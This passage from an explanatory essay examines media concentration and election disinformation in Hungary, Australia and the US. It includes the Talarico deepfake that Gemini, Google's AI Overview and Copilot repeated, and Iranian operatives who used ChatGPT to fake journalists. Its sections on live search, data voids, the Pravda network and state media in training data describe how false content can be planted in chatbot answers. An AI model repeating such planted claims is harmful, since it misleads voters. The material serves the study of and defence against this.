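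Suppose two owners each reach 40 per cent of voters. The first owner's audience follows one other source, so that owner's attention share is 20 per cent. The second owner's audience follows three other sources, so that owner's share is 10 per cent. The table gives the largest lead, in percentage points, that each owner could overturn.

| Attention share | Everyone is naive | A quarter of voters are naive |
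|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 2.6 |

The owners have the same audience, but the first has about twice the power. RTL and Telex could therefore weaken TV2's influence in Hungary just by becoming an additional source for TV2's viewers, even if none of them stopped watching TV2.

The model also illustrates how biased coverage could have helped Fidesz even though Orbán lost. Tisza won about 58 per cent of the votes cast for the two main parties. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the pro-government media had 40 per cent of all attention and that a quarter of voters were naive. In the model, Tisza would then have won about 64 per cent with honest reporting, so biased coverage could have reduced its share by six points without changing the winner.

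Several of the model's assumptions probably overstate an owner's power. It treats an owner's audience as politically typical, although many Hír TV viewers would have voted for Fidesz whatever they watched. It also assumes the owner can lie without losing viewers. Other simplifications could overstate or understate the owner's power. For example, the data that Kennedy and Prat (2019) used record only whether a person follows a source, so watching M1 for three hours a day counts the same as glancing at a headline.

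### What partisan channels have done to votes

Two studies provide a check on the upper limit, because accidents of supply gave some places a channel and left others without it.

DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 American towns, some of which had Fox News on cable by 2000. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns that had the channel. Fox persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is measured. This suggests that a quarter is a generous guess for the share of naive voters, though the two quantities aren't quite the same.

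The second study, *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011), found a much larger effect. It compared areas of Russia that could and couldn't receive NTV, the only national channel independent of the government, before the 1999 parliamentary election. NTV lowered the vote for the government's party by 8.9 points. That party was only a few months old, so voters knew little about it, and most had nowhere else on television to hear criticism of it.

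Russia in 1999 may be the better comparison for Hungary. It suggests that one independent channel can matter a lot when all the others take the same side, a lesson that applies to RTL rather than Hír TV. But Hungarians in 2026 also had Facebook and several independent news sites, so any single channel, whichever side it took, should have mattered less than NTV did in Russia.

Neither study tested AI content. Owners with large audiences need AI less than others do, because they already have presenters, editors and cameras. AI let Fidesz simulate an execution cheaply, but the party reached people through its official pages and its allies.

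### One owner or fifty newsrooms

A media owner with a large audience can both spread a false story and withhold the correction. Irish broadcasters had good reason to correct the fake withdrawal video, but Hungarians who watched only pro-government channels could not rely on those channels to correct a false story that suited the government.

Fragmented media are vulnerable in a different way, because a small outlet with two editors and no money for fact-checking can unknowingly publish a false story. Iranian operatives exploited this in the operation that Ahmed mentions, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October 2026.

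The operatives invented seven journalists and gave them social media accounts and, in most cases, American biographies. They instructed ChatGPT in Persian, used it to polish articles and write cover letters to editors, and hid their location. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already surfaced in March, when Meta shut down an Iranian campaign.

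The clearest fabrication in what Ahmed calls fabricated stories was the authors' identities. An opinion piece about the war between the United States and Iran can be accurate and still deceive readers about who wrote it and why. Publication also didn't always mean that an editor had been deceived. One fake author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, where anyone can publish without review, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Middle East Monitor, a British site, is a stronger example of deceived editors because it ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

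OpenAI rates the reach of such operations on a six-step scale, and it gave the articles a 4 and the operation's social media comments a 2. One outlet that shared the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, while the comments drew a few likes, many from the operatives' own accounts. The operatives still reported success to whoever was paying them by counting views of the posts they had commented under. None of this is evidence that the operation changed votes. Most of the articles were about the war, and only some were about American politics.

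A Russian operation in the same report was harder for an editor to catch. According to the operatives' own internal reports, they posed as a Peruvian education authority and got schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as a murderer. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The event took place, so an editor who checked whether it had happened would still have published the story.

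In one hypothetical country, 50 small outlets each have 1 per cent of the public's attention and a 20 per cent chance of accepting a planted story. In another, one company has 50 per cent of the public's attention and, with its larger staff, only a 2 per cent chance of accepting one.

| | 50 small outlets | One large company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one publishes | nearly 100% | 2% |
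| Attention reached on average | 10% | 1% |
| Attention reached if all are fooled | 50% | 50% |

Planting a story is easy in the first country, but the story will almost never reach more than a fifth of all attention. In the second country, planting a story nearly always fails, but a story that gets through reaches half of all attention. The comparison favours the large company only if its owner wants to publish the truth. An owner who wants the false story published doesn't have to be fooled, so the chance of publication rises from 2 per cent to 100 per cent.

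The example also assumes that the small outlets decide independently. If they copy from each other or from the same news agency, one mistake spreads to all of them. A chatbot's mistake also reaches readers of every outlet if they all rely on that chatbot to summarise the news.

### Would the Hungarian pattern apply to Australia?

Australia has unusually concentrated private media. News Corp, which the Murdoch family controls, publishes *The Australian*, the main tabloids in Sydney and Melbourne, and the main daily papers in Brisbane, Adelaide and Hobart. It also owns Sky News Australia. Its largest rival, Nine, owns a national television network, *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age*.

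Australia's most important difference from Hungary is its public broadcaster. Hungary's public channel gave the government and Fidesz about two-thirds of its political airtime. The Australian government funds the ABC but can't direct its news coverage, which by law must be accurate and impartial. The ABC gives people across the country an alternative to News Corp, which in Prat's terms lowers News Corp's attention share even among loyal readers of its papers.

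News Corp also doesn't depend on one party. In Hungary, Fidesz's allies, the public broadcaster and state advertisers all worked in the party's favour, whereas an Australian government that loses News Corp's support can't replace the company's editors. In 2025 most of News Corp's big-city papers backed the Liberal–National coalition in their editorials, and the coalition lost heavily. As in Hungary, the defeat doesn't show that media support had no effect.

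But private owners aren't accountable to voters, and Australian law gives editors a lot of freedom. News and editorial content generally doesn't count as campaign spending under the new caps, so a month of favourable front pages doesn't use up any of a party's limit. Section 329 also doesn't stop a newspaper from printing false claims about a candidate. An owner could also influence the later choices on a ranked ballot without changing readers' first choices, for instance by urging them to put one party last.

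Compulsory voting affects the calculation too. Suppose 80 regular voters each follow four sources, including channel X, which gives X an attention share of 25 per cent. Compulsory voting then brings in ten people who follow only X, and its share rises to 33 per cent. If all voters are naive, the largest lead that X could overturn rises from 33 points to 50. This makes X's owner more powerful if X is a partisan channel, but it weakens a partisan rival if X is the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. It would be worth finding out whether reluctant Australian voters follow partisan channels or the ABC, though some probably follow neither.

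An Australian media owner would struggle to decide a national election, as Orbán's allies tried and failed to do in Hungary. But the upper limit on media influence is no reassurance in a very close seat. Bradfield was decided by 26 votes, about 0.02 per cent of the vote, and almost any local news source could shift more votes than that.

*Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (Prat, Knight First Amendment Institute) proposes that regulators use attention share to review media mergers. In Australia, regulators would count a company's newspapers, television and websites together before letting it buy more. The proposal wouldn't restrain an owner who already has a large share and decides to use it, a problem Hungary's new government now faces. OSW (2026) expects Orbán's camp to keep its influence in parts of the media despite losing power.

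## Chatbots that repeat false election stories

On 20 October 2026, an account on X posted two videos in which a young man said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, had sexually assaulted him at school in 2012. The accusation was false, and the man in the videos was very likely AI-generated. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the claim when researchers asked about it. The Iranian operatives who invented journalists had to get their articles past an editor before they could benefit from a publication's credibility, but this claim reached the AI tools' answers without an editor's approval.

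### From the video to the answers

The account behind the fake video used the name of a real man, one of Talarico's former pupils at the San Antonio middle school where he taught from 2011 to 2013. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) quotes the man, who called the video "very bad AI", described Talarico as a great teacher and guessed that somebody had used his Facebook pictures. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes the same misuse of names and photographs in attacks on two Democratic Senate candidates.

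Graphika, Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). In 2024 Storm-1516 made almost the same accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president and another former teacher. That time it paid an actor from West Africa to play the pupil, Clemson researcher Darren Linvill told PolitiFact in a fact-check reprinted in Ravitch's *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (2026). The new videos used AI instead of an actor, but the method was otherwise much the same.

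*Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026) covers the accounts that then spread the claim by reposting it. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, covers the role of AI tools in the spread, using tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
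| September | Somebody opens the X account, with Romania as its sign-up country |
| 19 October | Early voting begins in Texas |
| 20 October | The videos appear, and about 15 marketing bots and then larger political accounts repost them |
| 21 October, morning | Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeat the accusation |
| 21 October, about 1 p.m. in Texas | Lead Stories searches two news sites and finds no report of the accusation from an established outlet |
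| 21 October, by 1:45 p.m. | NewsGuard's rebuttal is online |
| By 22 October | X has suspended the account, but other accounts have shared the claim |

The least documented step is how the accusation got from the videos into the answers. AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, listed sources for its answer, but none of them mentioned the accusation. It may have drawn on a page or post that it didn't cite, or built its answer from the wording of the question. The web pages that carried the accusation to Gemini and Copilot are unknown.

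NewsGuard asked whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse, and in a narrow sense he had been, by an anonymous account. A good answer would have said that an unverified account had posted the accusation and that no news organisation had confirmed it. It was false to say that a former student had accused him, but a voter would hardly notice the difference between the two answers.

It is also unknown when the tools stopped giving the false answer. A rebuttal was available to them from early afternoon on 21 October, but Google and Microsoft didn't reply to NewsGuard's questions. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms. Microsoft had also warned that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete".

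### How many voters saw the answers?

Nobody outside the companies knows how many people saw chatbots repeat the false stories. The figure most often quoted, more than 850,000 in the first 24 hours, counts views of the videos, not of chatbot answers. It comes from the threat intelligence company Alethea, although the Council on Foreign Relations writes that 850,000 people watched. Most people on X can't vote in Texas, and bots may also have inflated the count, as they did for the fake celebrity videos described in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

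The chatbot's answers probably reached far fewer people than the videos did. A voter who asks whether Talarico has been accused of something has usually heard the rumour already and has some doubt about it. In that case the chatbot does little to spread the story, but it can raise or lower the number of doubters who end up believing it.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who ask about a rumour would have believed it without asking. After a correct answer 10 of them believe it, and after a false answer 60 do. If a share *f* of the answers is false, the number of believers afterwards is

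10 + 50*f*

In this invented example, when a quarter of the chatbots' answers are false, 22.5 people in 100 believe the rumour, fewer than if nobody had asked. The chatbots do net harm only when more than 40 per cent of their answers are false. An average taken over many months can therefore be reassuring even if the chatbots do harm on the first morning of a rumour. On the morning of 21 October, three widely used tools failed at once.

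Believing the story may not change a person's vote. Many of the Texans most willing to believe it would have voted for Ken Paxton anyway.

### Training data and live search

Text on the web can shape a chatbot's answer in two ways, and they suit different attackers.

The slower way is through training. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers when a prediction is wrong. A phrase that appears in thousands of articles becomes a likely continuation, regardless of who wrote them or why. Developers stop collecting text well before they release a model. A video from 20 October can't have been in the training data of a tool that repeated the video's claims on 21 October, so the Talarico answers must have come from somewhere else.

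Chatbots most likely pick up false election stories through live search. When someone asks about a recent event, the tool turns the question into one or more web searches and gives the model passages from the results along with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages and from what it learned in training. An attacker can influence that answer with a few pages that match the question, rather than thousands of articles, provided that hardly anyone else has written about the subject.

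Researchers call such a gap a data void. The fruitless news search by Lead Stories shows that at lunchtime on 21 October, a search tool could find the accusation, people repeating it, and almost nothing from anyone who had checked it. Search engines had this problem long before chatbots and used to return Kremlin propaganda on subjects that few others covered. A page of links shows the reader who is making a claim, but a chatbot restates the claim in its own words, so the reader can't see who made it unless the chatbot names the source.

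A company can suppress a bad search summary within hours of hearing about it, but a falsehood the model learned in training may remain until the company retrains it. A last-minute lie about a candidate can reach a chatbot's answers only through search. Planting falsehoods in training data suits a government that controls its press and can wait years for results.

### State media in the training data

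A 2026 study in *Nature*, by researchers at institutions including the University of Oregon and Purdue University, looked at governments of that kind. In a case study of China, the researchers asked language models the same questions in Chinese and English about the country's government and leaders. The answers in Chinese were more positive, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The researchers concluded that Beijing's control of the media had given it some influence over what the models write in Chinese. They also compared countries and found the same pattern in others with little media freedom.

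A government that owns or censors the press can influence chatbots without intending to. It fills the public record with favourable articles and keeps critical ones out, and a model trained on that record learns the imbalance. English text about China comes from many countries, so no single government has the same control over it.

A difference between languages could have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may hold different opinions from people who write in English, regardless of censorship. The comparison across countries makes an explanation specific to China less likely, though countries with little press freedom also resemble each other in other ways. To isolate the effect of state media, researchers have to train one model with the state's articles and an otherwise identical one without them.

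For elections, the finding matters most where a governing party controls much of the news in a language that few outsiders write. A voter there who replaces state television with a chatbot may get a milder version of the same coverage. Andrea Prat's measure of media power would not capture this, because it counts only the sources that people know they follow. The effect can also cross borders: a voter in Melbourne who asks in Chinese about relations with Beijing may get an answer more favourable to Beijing than a neighbour who asks in English. That is an extrapolation, because the questions tested were about governments and leaders, not Australian candidates, and nobody measured votes.

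### The Pravda network and Australia

Russia has no such hold over English, but pro-Kremlin groups publish a great deal in it. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a set of websites that pose as news outlets. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that 150 of these sites had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, according to infoDOCKET (2025). Decode39 reports that the network had nearly 300 sites by the time of a 2026 audit of Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

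One example from the later audit is the claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying every month while crossing the river Tisza into Hungary to avoid the draft. Eleven of the network's sites amplified it. At that rate, about 22,000 people would have died between the invasion of February 2022 and March 2026. Ukrainian officials put the number of deaths at 70 across all of the country's borders.

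Researchers disagree about whether the people who run such sites are targeting chatbots. Some think they flood the web with articles deliberately to get false claims into AI systems. Others think chatbots pick up these pages mainly where nothing better exists. The Council on Foreign Relations leans towards the second view in the Talarico case and considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting language models or benefiting from them by accident. AI companies should block the network's sites if the number of articles is the main problem. But if the main problem is a lack of better sources, blocking 300 sites achieves little, because the next false story will come from a new account.

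The Pravda network also has an Australian edition, with articles about the country's politics that chatbots can find. Officials saw no apparent effect on the 2025 federal election, but their evidence is better at ruling out a large operation than a small influence on chatbots' answers. The electoral commission can add a false public Facebook post to its register, but conversations with chatbots are private, and voters have no reason to report answers they believe.

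### What the audits found

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran the most careful recent comparison. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had and asked why. They put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots, all with web access, and compared the answers with results from four search engines and with the AI summaries that three of them display.

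An answer counted as a debunk only if it rejected the false premise at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its source, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots' answers met this standard about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots also had fewer complete failures than the search engines. A search engine failed completely when every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six chatbots corrected the premise.

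The summaries shown above search results did worse than either. They too debunked most of the stories, but they left false ones unchallenged more often than ordinary search links did. Google's summaries usually succeeded, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed.

The questions, the chatbots and the scoring all changed between the two tests, so these results don't show an improvement on the one-third failure rate of March 2025. The NPR questions were also all in English, which has more good reporting to find than most languages.

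Google objected that such questions are "rare" and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links. Such questions are rare in ordinary use, but they become common on the day a false story breaks. Whether the context helps depends on how far people read. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta's chatbot credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and only warned in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

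Some failures came from the sources the chatbots used. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in failed answers than in successful ones. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He has also found that fact-checks can greatly improve the answers once they enter a model's training data.

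In the Brennan Center's tests before the midterms, chatbots often failed to recognise AI-made media but mostly resisted conspiracy theories about elections. Part of the reason is that theories about stolen votes have circulated for years and thousands of articles rebut them, so a model can answer well without examining any evidence. No such articles exist for a new video. A voter who showed a chatbot the Talarico clip on the first day would have been asking it to detect the fake from the footage itself, which chatbots often do badly. Specialised detection software rated the two videos as more than 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated, but the strongest proof came from a reporter who phoned the man whose name was on the account.

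Companies can quickly fix the errors an audit finds, but those fixes don't prevent errors about new rumours. After NPR shared the questions that Microsoft's summaries had got wrong, those questions no longer produced any summary. Google had already updated some of its answers.

### How concentrated are the sources?

If AI tools take most of their news from a few publishers, those publishers gain influence over people who never open their pages. Economists measure concentration of this kind with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

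HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index runs from nearly 0, for a market with many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives the largest ones the most weight. Suppose one chatbot spreads its news citations evenly over 20 brands and another gives half its citations to a single brand.

| | Shares of citations | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 20 brands with 5% each | 500 |
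| One dominant brand | 1 brand with 50%, 10 brands with 5% each | 2,750 |

The second figure would worry a competition authority, but it isn't comparable with a figure for newspapers or television. A share of citations counts links in answers, a share of newspaper sales counts copies, and attention share measures what people say in surveys that they follow. A study by the Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation, summarised by EU DisinfoLab, put 675 queries on five topics to five AI systems in Germany. It criticises how little the systems reveal about their choice of sources. Even a perfect count from such a test describes answers to the researchers' questions, not to the ones German voters ask.

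Citations are also an unreliable record of what shaped an answer. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. In the Talarico case, the cited pages didn't mention the accusation. An index built from those citations would have included any respectable sites cited but missed the Russian operation.

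A low score is not always better, either. A false story is harder to plant in a tool that cites five careful newsrooms than in one that cites five hundred sites of every quality, for the same reason that it is harder to plant in one large newsroom than in fifty small ones. The tool that cites five newsrooms is vulnerable when they haven't covered the story yet and it answers anyway.

The concentration of the tools may matter more. Checking several chatbots gives less protection than it seems to, since they all search the same web and can be misled by the same gaps in its information. A voter who distrusted Gemini on 21 October and checked Copilot would have found that the two rival companies' chatbots agreed, and taken that as confirmation.

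How much this matters depends on how many voters ask. In the autumn survey cited by Xinhua, AI search summaries had already reached about two in five American voters, twice the share who planned to use AI to research a race. The summaries also did worse than the chatbots in July. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 test questions, and users can't turn it off. But the survey counts people who received any election information this way, such as polling hours, and most of that information was presumably correct.

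### Where a wrong answer costs a vote

Nobody had instructed the chatbots in these cases to persuade, unlike in the eight-week experiment on a basic income. Unintentional errors can do similar damage, and how much depends on what the voting rules require of voters.

Instructions for a ranked ballot are an obvious weak point because numbering rules differ between Australian elections, and a chatbot may give the rules for the wrong one. Suppose 120,000 people vote in a House seat and a tenth of them ask an AI tool how to fill in the ballot. If one answer in 20 is wrong, and half of the people who get a wrong answer follow it despite the instructions printed on the ballot, 300 ballots become invalid. If those voters favour the leading candidate by 55 to 45, her lead shrinks by 30 votes, which is more than the 26 votes that decided Bradfield.

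A ballot that takes a single mark leaves much less to get wrong. American voters face different risks, because registration deadlines and identification rules vary by state and a missed deadline can't be undone. Where voting is compulsory, the danger is that a chatbot wrongly tells a voter she is exempt. If she believes it, she can face a penalty as well as lose her vote. Compulsory voting also brings out people who have avoided politics all year, and many of them may well ask a chatbot before they vote.

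Companies can largely prevent errors of this sort. Each of these questions has an official answer months before the election, so a chatbot can send the voter to the electoral commission's page. Claims about candidates rarely have an official answer. The false withdrawal in Buenos Aires is a partial exception because the court had records, but few voters could have consulted them on a Saturday night. As with the fake withdrawals, a ranked ballot would protect voters whom a chatbot left unsure, but not those it convinced.

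Early voting can make a false story more or less harmful. A Texan who voted on the morning of 21 October could not change her vote when the rebuttal appeared that afternoon. But if half of the electorate votes early, spread evenly over 12 days, only about 4 per cent votes on any one of those days, and those who vote later have time to hear the correction. Where nearly everybody votes on a single Sunday, they all vote during the data void that follows a false story from Saturday evening.

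The gap can also last for an entire campaign. The one around Talarico closed within a day or so because reporters rushed to cover a Senate race that might decide control of the chamber. Candidates for county judge don't get that attention, nor does the eleventh name on an Australian ballot with 13 candidates. The Australian voter still has to number that candidate, so she has a good reason to ask a chatbot, and the only page it finds may be one that a rival wrote.
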